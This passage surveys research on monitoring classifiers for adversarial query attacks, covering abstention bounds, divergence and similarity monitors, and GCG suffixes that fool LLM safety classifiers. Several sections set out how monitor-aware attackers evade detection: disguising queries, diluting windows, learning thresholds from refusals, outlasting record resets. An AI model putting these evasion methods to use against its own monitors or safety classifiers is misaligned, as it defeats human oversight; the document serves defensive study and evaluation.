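The completeness guarantee applies only when the test distribution exactly matches the training distribution, so these algorithms may reject a test set after a tiny, harmless shift. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gives versions that accept test distributions within a total variation distance of the training distribution proportional to ε. These versions still don't help an operator whose traffic is 40% printed digits.

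Deciding whether to reject a whole window of inputs isn't fundamentally easier to compute than deciding about each input. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) showed that if the training distribution can be anything, an efficient algorithm for rejecting windows yields an efficient one for judging individual inputs. Whenever the window-level algorithm rejects, it has distinguished the window from the training data, and their method combines many such weak distinctions into a decision about each input. Known obstacles to judging individual inputs, even with linear rules, therefore apply to whole windows too.

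### Abstaining in a live stream

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, study a setting closer to a deployed classifier. Queries arrive one at a time, and each is either a fresh draw from P or an input chosen by the attacker, who can send any number of them. For each query, the classifier answers or abstains, then learns the correct label. Its loss counts every wrong answer and every abstention on a draw from P, but not abstentions on the attacker's inputs.

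Suppose the correct rule is a cut-off on a single score, and a mail filter has to learn it. The cut-off must lie between the highest score among the legitimate messages seen so far and the lowest among the spam. An attacker who keeps sending messages with scores in this gap can force unlimited mistakes from a filter that must always answer, but a filter that abstains there never gives a wrong answer.

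Abstaining inside the gap rarely affects ordinary mail. After n ordinary messages, the next one can fall inside the gap only if it lies closer to the cut-off than every earlier message on its side. The chance of this is at most 2/(n + 1), so the expected number of needless abstentions over a million messages is at most about 28. An attacker who searches the gap by bisection also helps the filter, because every revealed label narrows the gap.

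For more complicated rules, abstaining whenever there is any doubt would leave too many ordinary inputs unanswered. The algorithm instead measures the remaining uncertainty as the probability that k random inputs from P could still receive every combination of labels. If both labels for a new input would leave at least 60% of this uncertainty, it abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the label that would leave more. Each wrong answer therefore removes at least 40% of the remaining uncertainty, which limits how many there can be.

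If the defender knows P exactly, the expected number of wrong answers over T queries is at most d² log T, with at most 6d needless abstentions. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improved both limits. For d = 10 and a million queries, the figures are:

| Result | Wrong answers, at most | Needless abstentions, at most |
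|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | about 1,400 | 60 |
| Blanchard and colleagues | about 480 | 2 |

Both limits hold even if almost all the queries are hostile and the attacker chooses each one after seeing the earlier answers. No divergence monitor offers a comparable limit. But 480 wrong answers are still possible, and the limit doesn't restrict which inputs they fall on.

The operator also needs to know P, which a benign reference only approximates. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) proves that when P is unknown, the total of wrong answers and needless abstentions can grow in proportion to √T even when d = 1. Blanchard and colleagues found the exact trade-off for attackers who fix their inputs in advance. For any α from 0 up to 1, the operator can hold wrong answers to the order of T^α with needless abstentions on the order of d · T^(1−α), and no method does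 better in general. Holding wrong answers to a constant number therefore means abstaining on a constant share of ordinary traffic.

Query attackers can choose each input based on earlier answers. When they do this and P is unknown, *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gives guarantees only for classes with additional structure, such as linear rules, and leaves the general case open. Even for linear rules, the later bound of Blanchard and colleagues includes a term p⁵ log⁵ T, which is about 50 billion before constants for ten features and a million queries.

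All these results also assume that the operator learns the correct label after each answer. A mail provider gets some labels from users who report spam, but many services get none for days or weeks.

### Detecting adversarial examples one at a time

A detector that reliably recognized each adversarial example on arrival would avoid the problem of hidden errors, however rare they were. But Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives reason to doubt that such a detector is much easier to build than a classifier that gets these inputs right.

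Suppose a detector labels an ordinary input x correctly, and for every altered version within distance ε either gives the correct label or refuses to answer. Tramèr turns it into a classifier that labels every version within ε/2 correctly:

1. Given an altered input x′, ask the detector for a label, and use it if there is one.
2. If the detector refuses, search all inputs within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and use that label.

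The search always succeeds, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts it. Any point the search finds lies within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, where the detector never gives a wrong label. Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector for ε that rejects any input with a differently labeled neighbor within ε/2.

The search in step 2 is far too slow to run. But the construction needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that lack of data limits current robust classifiers more than lack of computing power does. A detector with very strong results would therefore imply a surprising advance in classification. He checked 14 published detectors and found that the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any then known. One reportedly had 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy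 at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 evaluations had used only fixed attacks that were not designed to evade the detector.

This argument applies to any part of a monitor that judges each input by itself, but not to monitors of whole sequences. Step 2 relies on the detector giving the same verdict on an input whatever came before it. A history monitor's verdict depends on earlier queries, and it flags searches like the one through thousands of neighbors of x′. It also doesn't meet Tramèr's definition of a robust detector, because it accepts an adversarial example that arrives alone. A high detection rate for searches therefore doesn't imply a breakthrough in classification and isn't suspicious for that reason. History monitors instead face a trade-off between catching searches and flagging honest customers.

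## Do divergence monitors catch attacks in experiments?

Researchers have mostly tested divergence monitors on sets of finished adversarial examples and on traffic from customers who are copying a model. In both cases, the monitors do well when attack inputs fill the window of inputs being checked, and much worse when they make up only a small share of it. These results are indirect evidence about query attacks, because both cases differ from an attacker searching for a misclassified input.

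### Sets of finished adversarial examples

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, argued that a set of adversarial examples must follow a different distribution from the training data, because otherwise the classifier would label most of them correctly. They tested whether MMD could detect this difference in handwritten digits, Android apps and blood-serum measurements. For each attack, they compared a sample of adversarial examples with an equal number of ordinary inputs, using a Gaussian kernel on the raw inputs and allowing a false-positive rate of 5%. They repeated each comparison 200 times with new samples and counted the attack as detected only if the test raised an alarm every time.

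By this strict standard, 50 examples were enough to detect most attacks, and 10 were enough for the easiest. But these attacks were crude. The fast gradient sign method, for instance, changes every pixel by the same amount, in whichever direction increases the classifier's error. In the digit tests that amount was 27.5% of the pixel's range, while Chen and colleagues allowed only 5% in their attacks. Even with 500 examples, the test missed an attack that changed one pixel on average. That attack targeted a decision tree, which classifies a picture through a series of yes-or-no checks.

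The MMD values suggest that the test responded to how much the pixels had changed, not to whether the change fooled the classifier. Two sets of unaltered digits had an MMD of 0.105 between them, and the one-pixel attack gave 0.100. A weaker version of the fast gradient attack, with a 7% change, gave 0.281. Mirroring the digits gave 0.306.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, repeated the test with a stronger attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces the label the attacker wants. MMD no longer detected a set of 100 altered digits. On CIFAR-10 it failed even with 10,000 images, the whole test set. The attacker didn't try to evade the test or need to know that it existed. Grosse and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that their approach is vulnerable to attacks of this kind, which take more computation.

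Carlini and Wagner also showed why digits are a misleading test case. The border pixels of an ordinary digit picture are almost always exactly zero, and a typical attack makes some of them slightly positive. Another detector they examined worked on digits only for this reason, and it did not separate adversarial examples from ordinary pictures on CIFAR-10. A third detector measured how typical an input's features were of the class the network assigned. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial examples scored as more typical than the original pictures.

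The ordinary and adversarial pictures had very different distributions even though the test failed to tell them apart. The CIFAR-10 network mislabeled 8.5% of ordinary pictures. If it mislabeled every adversarial picture, the total variation distance between the two distributions was at least 0.915. The test missed this difference because it compared the pictures' pixels rather than how the network responded to them.

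Gao and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis in 2021. Their test combines the classifier's features, a tuned kernel and the wild bootstrap. They ran it against six attacks, mostly with sets of 500 pictures and pixel changes of up to about 3%, and it detected more of them than any of the six existing tests they compared it with. It also worked when the features came from a network other than the one under attack. But two alternatives that they built from features popular in other detectors flagged ordinary pictures far more than 5% of the time, because those features react to almost any disturbance.

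Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, measured how much less often Gao and colleagues' test detects attacks as the sets get smaller. Against a standard white-box attack with pixel changes of at most 1.6%, the test detected 29% of sets of 10 adversarial pictures, 49% of sets of 20 and 83% of sets of 50.

They suggest that MMD is the wrong statistic for the job. It mainly compares where two sets of features are centered, and adversarial examples often differ in how widely their features are spread. Their alternative, Variance Discrepancy, measures the spread of a set as

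V = 1 − (average similarity between two of its members)

and squares the difference between the V of the window and the V of the reference. If two ordinary pictures have an average similarity of 0.4, V is 0.6 for the reference. A window of pictures that resemble one another less has a higher V. Zhou and colleagues also combined this statistic with a second one, which adds random noise to each picture and measures how much its features move. The table shows how often each test flagged a set of 50 pictures as the adversarial share fell.

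| Adversarial share of the 50 pictures | Gao and colleagues | Variance Discrepancy | Combined test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 82.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 34.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 19.6% | 99.8% | 90.0% |
| 20% | 5.2% | 77.8% | 35.0% |
| 0% (false positives) | 4.0% | 6.0% | 3.8% |

When 20% of the pictures are attacks, the older test is barely more likely to raise an alarm than on clean pictures. Variance Discrepancy does much better, and beats the combined test at the lower shares. Zhou and colleagues point out that a harmless shift that changes the spread of the features can also set off these tests.

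All of these experiments used finished adversarial examples, each the result of a separate, successful attack on a different picture. A 50-picture set with a 20% share of adversarial examples contains ten of them. The targeted Boundary Attack on CIFAR-10 needs about 14,720 queries per picture, so producing those ten would take about 147,000 queries. A monitor that raised its first alarm over the finished pictures would have missed the entire search. The search queries would also look different from the sets in these tests, because nearly all would be near-copies of the same few pictures. The experiments most closely resemble a transfer attack in which someone prepares many examples elsewhere and sends them close together.

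### Windows of traffic from model copying

Liu and colleagues came closer to live monitoring by testing language-model traffic. They paired attack queries from four published methods for copying a model with ordinary queries, making 14 pairs. The attack queries included medical questions, prompts for a reading-comprehension test and sentences from Wikipedia, while the ordinary queries included chat messages, news items and film reviews. They computed MMD on features from a sentence encoder, a network that turns text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning.

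They compared MMD with several older detectors, adapted to the same windows of 1,500 queries. The table includes two of these. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far each query lies from the average benign query, relative to how much benign queries vary. PRADA, from Juuti and colleagues, examines the spacing between queries.

| Attack share | Attack queries in the window | MMD | Mahalanobis | PRADA |
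|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (false positives) | 0 | 0.3% | 14.2% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 75 | 59.0% | 70.5% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 150 | 93.7% | 83.2% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 375 | 100% | 91.9% | 58.2% |
| 50% | 750 | 100% | 99.0% | 66.3% |
| 100% | 1,500 | 100% | 100% | 77.8% |

The Mahalanobis detector does better at a 5% share, but it also flags one clean window in seven. Lowering MMD's threshold can similarly increase both detection and false positives. On five of the pairs, setting the threshold so that 10% of single benign comparisons exceeded it, instead of 5%, raised detection at a 5% share from 74.4% to 83.6% and false positives from none to 1.6%. The 0.3% false-positive rate in the table is about six of 2,100 windows. Those windows reused the same held-out queries many times, so the rate is less certain than it would be with 2,100 independent windows.

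Detection rates also varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. Copying methods that used templates or stayed within medicine were easier to detect. Sentences from Wikipedia were harder to detect because they resembled the ordinary queries. Detection at a 5% share ranged from 52.0% to 72.1% across five sentence encoders.

PRADA did badly partly because Juuti and colleagues designed it for images. When Liu and colleagues applied the original version to each user's full stream of text queries, it flagged 51.6% of ordinary users and 49.0% of attackers, so its alarms did not distinguish the two groups.

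These detection rates may not apply to a search for a misclassified input, and the 59.0% could be too high or too low for that case. Someone copying a model wants answers on a wide range of inputs, and the copying queries in this study often covered different subjects from the ordinary ones. A spammer rewording one message stays on one subject, which may be an ordinary one. Seventy-five versions of the message would form a tight cluster among the features of ordinary mail, so the signal would be the window's lack of variety rather than unfamiliar queries.

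The effect of dilution carries over. An untargeted Square Attack on an ImageNet network takes about 73 queries on average, so it would make up less than 5% of a 1,500-query window even if the attacker sent them all at once. A targeted Boundary Attack with 14,720 queries gives the monitor many more chances to detect it, because at a steady 10% of each window it would appear in about 98 successive windows.

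One way to avoid dilution is to judge each account separately, as Mei and colleagues do with their class-by-class comparison of features. If an attacker uses an account only for the attack, attack queries make up its entire window. Mei and colleagues aim to detect a copying method in which the attacker sends ordinary photographs from a different collection, such as CIFAR-100 photographs to a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They show that PRADA has trouble with this method because the distances between these photographs follow nearly the same bell curve as the distances between an honest customer's pictures. Mixing in 10% to 30% of genuine CIFAR-10 pictures made little difference. They report that their own detector substantially outperforms earlier ones, including when honest customers' pictures differ somewhat from the training data.

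They leave searches for adversarial examples to PRADA and similar monitors, which they think suit those attacks because the queries look so much alike. Their own detector might still respond to a search that starts from a cat photograph, since near-copies of one photograph vary far less than photographs of different cats, but their experiments are about attacks that copy a classifier.

### Constructed shifts in safety classifiers

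Leong tested monitors on classifiers that decide whether a prompt to a language model is harmful. The study is a single-author preprint, and many of its experiments are smaller than planned. The main one has 800 runs instead of the 3,600 that Leong registered in advance.

Each run began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 from one of five other collections: paraphrased harmful prompts, prompts in Singlish, harmful requests inside long conversations, real jailbreaks from public databases, and harmful prompts with an adversarial suffix. A KS monitor compared the classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with scores from the start of the stream. Leong counted a run as a success if the monitor raised its first alarm after the switch and raised none on a separate stream of harmless prompts. The monitor succeeded in 694 of the 800 runs (86.8%). With a window of 100, the alarm came about 40 queries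 after the switch on average.

The monitor eventually raised an alarm in every run. In the 106 failures, it either raised an alarm too early or also raised one on the harmless stream, so the failures were false alarms rather than missed shifts.

The test was easy because every query after the switch came from the new collection. Most of the new prompts were also harmful, while the reference prompts were harmless. A working safety classifier gives harmful prompts high scores, so a change in the scores shows that harmful prompts are arriving, which the individual scores already showed. As Leong acknowledges, the experiment measures whether the monitor detects a constructed change in scores, so it doesn't show whether the monitor would detect a drop in the classifier's accuracy.

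Leong's simulation of diluted attacks is more demanding. To catch at least 80% of streams, the KS monitor needed attack queries to make up 20% of the stream, while CUSUM, the running total, needed only 4%. At those shares, the KS monitor took about 365 queries, about 73 of them from the attack, and CUSUM took 930, about 37 of them from the attack. At a 12% share, CUSUM caught every stream after an average of 88 queries, while the KS monitor caught 55% after an average of 1,421.

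Each share had only 20 attacked streams, and the scores came from a bell curve fitted to one classifier's scores on paraphrased prompts. Real attack scores could be much closer to ordinary ones, especially if the attack is succeeding.

### Why score monitors miss successful attacks

Leong next looked at 22 harmful prompts whose adversarial suffixes had fooled a classifier based on DeBERTa, a small language model. The suffixes came from greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack that uses the classifier's gradients to choose 20 extra tokens (words or fragments of words) to add to the end of a prompt. Because the attack is white-box, only the finished prompt needs to reach the target. The classifier had given the original prompts harmfulness scores of 0.95 or more, but it gave nearly all the altered ones about 0.01.

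Leong then streamed these prompts to the same classifier, with a KS monitor on its scores. The monitor raised an alarm in 2 of 40 runs. This 5% rate is below the 9.5% false-alarm rate that Leong had measured for this classifier on harmless streams, so the alarms are no evidence that the monitor detected the attack.

The monitor treats the scores of harmless prompts as normal, and the attacker is trying to produce a score like those, so the more successful the attack is, the harder it is to detect from the scores.

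Failed attacks can set off a divergence monitor. In the 800 runs, prompts with adversarial suffixes set off the DeBERTa classifier's monitor after an average of 37 queries, probably because some of the suffixes had failed and those prompts still had high scores.

Attacks that stop as soon as the label changes are less well hidden, because their final input is near the decision boundary and may well have an unusual score. But one unusual score barely changes a KS statistic computed over 100 queries.

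Monitoring the classifier's features may work better. Leong found that a simple linear rule could separate the DeBERTa features of suffixed prompts from those of harmless prompts almost perfectly. This is weak evidence that a monitor would catch successful attacks, because the suffixed prompts probably included failed attacks and the rule was trained on examples of both suffixed and harmless prompts.

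Disagreement between classifiers may offer another way to detect the 22 prompts. Llama Guard, a larger safety classifier that the attacker had not targeted, gave them an average score of 0.77, compared with 0.05 for harmless prompts, and it disagreed strongly with the targeted classifier about most of them. A KS monitor of Llama Guard's scores raised an alarm in 14 of the 40 runs, which is still a low rate, and the runs kept reusing the same 22 prompts. With windows of 200, none of the monitors was reliable.

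### Checking with a second classifier

Leong turned this disagreement into a detector. The operator sends each prompt to two classifiers and flags it if their scores differ by more than a threshold, which Leong set so that 5% of clean prompts would be flagged. The detector compares two answers to one input, so it is not a divergence monitor and needs neither a window nor an attack share. It can therefore catch a single finished adversarial example that no window-based monitor would notice.

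Of 100 GCG attacks on the DeBERTa classifier, 49 ended with a score below 0.5, which counts as harmless. Checking for disagreement with Llama Guard flagged 37 of those 49 (75.5%). When Leong replaced the optimized suffixes with random ones of the same length, the check flagged only 6 of the 49 prompts, so it was not simply detecting gibberish.

Text-Moderation, a classifier with the same architecture as the target but a different training history, did better still and flagged 46. The two classifiers together flagged 48, and adding a third did not increase the total. Leong found no clear advantage in choosing a second classifier with a different architecture, though with only four classifiers the experiment could easily have missed one.

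The check works because the harmful request is still in the prompt, and the suffix hides it only from the classifier it was optimized against. Leong tested Llama Guard on 50 suffixes that had fooled the DeBERTa classifier, and none made it score the prompt as harmless. The check may protect image classifiers less well. In Chen and colleagues' transfer test, most pictures altered to fool one network also fooled another trained on the same data. The check would still raise an alarm whenever the two networks gave different wrong labels.

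A threshold that flags 5% of clean prompts would produce 50,000 false alarms a day on a service with a million ordinary daily queries, and flagging a prompt when either of two extra classifiers disagrees with the primary one could almost double that. General-purpose language models did better in a variant that flags a prompt when they classify it as harmful and the primary classifier doesn't. GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, caught 41 of 49 adversarial prompts and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 1,000 harmless ones. However, the operator has to pay for a second model to read every query.

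The attacker in these tests optimized against one classifier and ignored the other, so the detection rates apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the check.

### Monitors on the search itself

A limited literature search found no study that ran a divergence monitor on the queries from an actual search for misclassified inputs, though several come close.

*When Not to Classify* (2017) argues that some probing should be easy to detect by its divergence from the training data. If an attacker sends random points from the whole input space, nearly every query will be an extreme outlier, and a group of them will be jointly very improbable under the training distribution. This should hold even if the attacker divides the queries among many bots. But the paper makes this argument about copying a model, and leaves the detection of copying to possible future work. The argument also wouldn't cover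 searches that start from an ordinary input.

Sethi and Kantardzic simulated an attacker who starts from a real input, sends variations increasingly far from it, and uses the classifier's answers to produce a large number of attack inputs. In their account, the drift comes from sending these attack inputs in bulk, not from the earlier probing.

In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) attacked a malware classifier together with its drift detector. They found that attacks designed for the classifier work differently on the detector, because the two have different purposes and techniques. An attack's success against a classifier therefore does not reliably predict whether it will show up as drift.

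Leong ran a query attack in which a language model rewrote each of 30 harmful prompts up to 20 times, using the DeBERTa classifier's score after each attempt. One rewrite got past DeBERTa, with a score of 0.47, but GPT-4o-mini caught it. Leong used these 600 queries to test the second-classifier check but not the KS monitor, although they would also have suited that test.

Without such a test, arithmetic gives a rough idea of how MMD would compare with a history monitor. A window of 1,500 queries contains about 1.12 million pairs. If 75 of the queries are near-copies from one search, they form 2,775 pairs with each other, about 0.25% of the total. In the example with an average similarity of 0.4, these pairs raise the average only to 0.4015. The Variance Discrepancy of Zhou and colleagues depends on the same average, so V would fall from 0.6 to 0.5985. Whether a monitor could detect these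 changes depends on how much the values vary across ordinary windows.

A history monitor such as Blacklight avoids this dilution because it looks for the closest match instead of the average, so it doesn't matter how many unrelated queries arrive in between.

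## What happens when the attacker knows about the monitor?

Most of the detection rates so far apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the monitor or doesn't try to avoid it. A determined attacker can read the defenders' papers and adjust the search until it no longer triggers the monitor.

Security engineers usually assume that the attacker knows how a system works and lacks only its secret keys. In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) apply this rule to query monitors and argue that tests against an attacker who ignores the defence overstate its strength. An operator can still rely on secrets that it can replace if they leak, such as the random value that Blacklight mixes into its hashes or the encoder weights in Chen and colleagues' monitor.

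An operator's response to alarms also leaks information. When the operator refuses a query or cancels an account, the attacker learns that some recent query was too close to an earlier one. Chen and colleagues estimate that an attacker could learn about 5.6 bits about their encoder from each cancelled account, so imitating it would probably take thousands of accounts. The operator can reduce the leak by cancelling accounts only when their query count reaches a power of two. This happens about 21 times in the first million queries, so a cancellation reveals at most log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits. The drawback is that the attacker gets up to twice as many queries from each account.

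### The cost of spreading queries out

An attacker can get past a similarity check by sending less similar queries, but these carry less information. The bound on the error in HopSkipJump's gradient estimate grows with the square of the distance between the candidate and its noisy copies. As that distance grows, the attacker needs more queries to make the same progress, or the search fails.

Chen and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10. At the widest noise with which NES still worked reasonably well, its noisy copies were about 2.32 from the image they were made from, up from 0.03. That is less than half the distance needed to evade a monitor that compares raw pixels. The Boundary Attack no longer converged when its steps were large enough to avoid detection.

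Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, found the same trade-off with Blacklight and PIHA. Wider noise made attack queries harder to detect at any given false-positive rate, but the gradients estimated from it increased the classifier's error less. These measurements are better evidence for the trade-off than the paper's theorem, which can't be right for very small noise. The theorem implies that the estimated gradient has nearly the correct length, but the estimate as they define it shrinks to zero along with the noise.

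The attacker has one way around this trade-off. The search needs queries whose answers give information about the same picture, but the queries don't have to look alike. If the monitor treats an altered picture as new but the classifier treats it like the original, the attacker can hide without giving up much. How well a similarity monitor holds up therefore depends on how closely its measure of similarity matches the classifier's.

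### Disguised queries

Chen and colleagues tested their own monitor against attackers who knew about it. They altered every query before sending it, either with simple image changes or with a neural network trained to make images look very different while keeping their label. They also tried a hybrid attack that gathers labels from widely spaced queries, trains a substitute model on them and attacks that model instead.

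The last column compares the number of alarms with the most the monitor could have raised, which is one for every 51 queries.

| Attack | Disguise | Success rate | Average queries | Average alarms | Share of possible alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | none | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 | 100% |
| NES | best simple change, mild | 55% | 13,500 | 264 | 100% |
| NES | best simple change, strong | 43% | 24,500 | 481 | 100% |
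| NES | learned | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 37% |
| Boundary Attack | none | 100% | 14,700 | 288 | 100% |
| Boundary Attack | simple change | 2% | 24,100 | 473 | 100% |
| Boundary Attack | learned | 61% | 34,200 | 240 | 36% |
| Hybrid | widely spaced queries | 14% | 8,192 | 82 | 51% |

The simple disguises did not hide any of the search, and they caused fewer alarms than the standard NES attack only because Chen and colleagues had also adjusted NES to use far fewer queries. The learned disguise did hide part of the search, cutting the alarms to about a third of the maximum. An attacker would still lose about 97 accounts for each success, and more in practice, because the averages seem to leave out failed attempts.

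Simple changes to the queries made the Boundary Attack fail for a different reason. The attack sets its step size according to the classifier's recent answers, and the answers to the altered queries gave it inaccurate information about the boundary, so it shrank its steps too early and stalled.

The monitor raised many more alarms with its encoder than when it compared raw pixels. Against strong simple changes, the full monitor raised 375 to 504 alarms per success, while the raw-pixel version raised 60 to 88. Against the learned disguise, the full monitor raised 97 alarms per success and the raw-pixel version raised 12.

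Chen and colleagues also estimated the time and money an attacker would need to trigger no alarms from a single account, even if the attacker knew exactly which queries would cause one. If the operator keeps queries for 100 hours, avoiding 97 alarms by waiting takes 9,700 hours, more than a year. If it keeps the last 10,000 queries instead, the attacker would have to send about 970,000 queries to push the suspicious ones out of the record. That would cost roughly $1,500 at Google's 2019 prices, compared with about $20 without the monitor. Storage would cost the operator at most 14 cents per user per month. These figures are for one adversarial example and assume that nobody finds a better way to disguise the queries.

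### A theoretical limit on detection

Hooda and colleagues derived an upper limit on how often a similarity monitor can detect noisy copies, given its false-positive rate. Their monitor turns each input into features and flags a query if its features lie within a distance τ of those of an earlier query. They assume that the features roughly preserve distance. If two inputs are a distance D apart, their features are at least K_L · D and at most K_U · D apart. The argument then runs as follows:

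1. The attacker adds noise u to a picture. The monitor can flag the result only if |u| ≤ τ/K_L, because otherwise the features are more than τ apart.
2. Any two ordinary pictures closer than τ/K_U cause a false alarm. Let M be the average distance between two ordinary pictures. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction M · K_U/τ of pairs are farther apart than τ/K_U.
3. The false-positive rate α is therefore at least 1 − M · K_U/τ, which means that τ is at most M · K_U/(1 − α).
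4. Putting this value into step 1 gives

detection rate ≤ probability that |u| ≤ (K_U/K_L) · M/(1 − α)

If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation β in each of d pixel values, its length is close to β√d. A larger β makes the noise longer and lowers the limit.

For realistic monitors, however, the limit is very loose. Suppose two CIFAR-10 pictures are 20 apart on average, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and K_U equals K_L. The right-hand side is then about 20, while the noise has a length of about 55β. The limit stays at essentially 100% until β reaches about 0.36, more than a third of the pixel range and far more noise than query attacks use. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% changes the right-hand side by less than 1%. Markov's inequality uses only the average distance between pictures, so the limit doesn't account for how rarely two ordinary pictures are very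 close.

Hooda and colleagues measured a much steeper trade-off on real monitors. In tests with a million pictures from each of two collections, a higher detection rate always came with more false positives. PIHA did better than Blacklight on small pictures, and both did poorly with wider noise on ImageNet photographs.

Two assumptions also narrow what the theory covers. An encoder trained to ignore rotation, the kind Chen and colleagues use, gives a picture and its rotated copy nearly the same features, so K_L is close to zero and the formula sets no limit. The false-positive rate is for a single pair of pictures, but a real monitor compares each query with everything in its record. If the rate is one in a million per pair and the record holds a million independent pictures, the monitor flags about 63% of ordinary queries. Reducing that to 0.1% requires a rate of about one in a billion per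 pair.

### The 2023 defeat and the defenders' answers

Li and colleagues presented Blacklight as robust against several powerful countermeasures. In 2023, Feng and colleagues published an attack that uses a monitor's refusals to determine how different its queries must be to avoid detection, and it largely defeated the similarity monitors that existed then. Newer monitors have performed much better against this attack in defenders' tests.

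Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Query Provenance Analysis for Robust and Efficient Query-based Black-box Attack Defense* that the attack keeps each query just outside the similarity threshold, but its queries still resemble one another more than ordinary ones do. Their monitor links each new query to the most similar earlier one, unless the two are too different. It then adds up the similarities of the links in each group of connected queries and looks for groups with unusually high totals. A small neural network checks the pattern of links in those groups to weed out false alarms.

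This works because the new monitor uses the total instead of the average. An attacker who knows about the monitor can weaken every link, which lowers the average, but the search still needs hundreds or thousands of queries, so the total keeps growing. In one NES attack, 97% of the queries got past Blacklight. In the corresponding attack on the new monitor, no two queries were similar enough to raise an alarm by themselves, but the group's total revealed the attack.

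Across six attacks and four image collections, the monitor-aware versions succeeded 77.6% of the time against Blacklight, 87.7% against PIHA and 4.1% against the new monitor. Two attacks on CIFAR-10 did better against the new monitor, at 20% and 18%, because they sometimes found an adversarial example within ten queries, and the monitor only checks groups of more than 15.

The monitor erases its record every 24 hours to save storage. Li, Zhang and colleagues calculate that an attacker who stopped at the first refusal each day would need 333 days, because the average attack takes 6,721 queries and the monitor reacts after about 20. But some attacks are much shorter. SurFree, a label-only attack, needed 167 queries on average on CIFAR-10, and the monitor took about 45 queries to react. That attack would take about four days if progress carries over from day to day.

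GWAD, which looks at the direction of the change from one query to the next, also held up well. Park and colleagues measured how often monitor-aware versions of four attacks succeeded:

| Attack | Blacklight | PIHA | GWAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 98% | 82% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 75% | 71% | 0% |
| QEBA (a label-only attack) | 98% | 95% | 0% |
| Square Attack | 96% | 100% | 5% |

Spacing the noisy copies farther apart doesn't help the attacker here, because the length of the noise cancels out in the derivation of Delta Similarity and the value stays near −0.5.

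Because GWAD needs the attacker's queries in sequence, an attacker can change the pattern by mixing in harmless ones. In one attack, this raised the average number of queries from 2,221 to 7,095. With enough harmless queries, GWAD alone detected almost nothing. Park and colleagues then added a screening step that compares a rough outline of each picture with those of recent ones and passes only similar pictures on to GWAD. This restored detection to above 99%, even with ten harmless queries for every attack query.

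The screening step brings back the dependence on similarity that GWAD was designed to avoid. An attacker who disguised queries so that their outlines looked different would keep them from reaching GWAD. In their main experiments, Park and colleagues tested the screened version on harmless queries and the unscreened version on the 2023 attack, so those results don't show how the screened version would handle both at once.

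Lee and colleagues point out that fast similarity checks only approximate the comparison the designer intends, so two pictures can be close by the intended measure but far apart by the approximation. They used this gap to get a modified Boundary Attack past Blacklight. Their own two-phase monitor relies on hidden randomness. It adds a secret random value to the pixels, rounds them partly at random and compares randomly chosen pieces of the picture, so an attacker who probes it gets inconsistent responses. In their tests, the 2023 attack settled on too little noise to avoid detection, even though it used about twice as much as it needed against Blacklight.

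None of these attacks succeeded within 50,000 queries. Without a monitor, HopSkipJump needed 20,000 to 24,000 and the Boundary Attack 30,000 to 35,000. But this is fairly weak evidence, because Lee and colleagues used only 20 images from each dataset. With no successes in 20 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 14%. Blacklight also stopped every attack on CIFAR-10 in this test, whereas Li, Zhang and colleagues found that monitor-aware versions of the same two attacks beat it 98% and 82% of the time, so the attacks in this test were probably much weaker or faced stricter limits. Lee and colleagues also tested only the first phase, so it is unclear how well the score test in the second phase would work against an attacker who knows about it.

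### An independent evaluation

The designers of these monitors also chose the attacks used to test them. *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Ali, Azad and colleagues, 2026) examined three recent monitors: GWAD, query provenance analysis, and the CLIP-based monitor of Wang and colleagues. Their designers had reported complete or nearly complete robustness, but the paper found the monitors less robust than claimed.

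GWAD and query provenance analysis were vulnerable to attacks that limited the change to each pixel. Their designers had mostly tested attacks that limited the overall size of the change. GWAD was vulnerable even though Ali and colleagues gave it an advantage by filling its histogram before the attack began. The CLIP-based monitor resisted existing attacks, but an attack designed to evade similarity monitors succeeded on 39% of images at ε = 0.05, the limit Wang and colleagues had used.

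Ali and colleagues recommend testing every future monitor in five ways:

- Measure its false-positive rate. This is especially important for a monitor that returns a stored answer to a flagged query, because an honest customer whose picture it confuses with another may get the wrong label.
- Limit the change to each pixel as well as the overall change.
- Try several sizes of limit.
- Let the attacker start again with different random choices.
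- Include an attack designed to evade that particular monitor.

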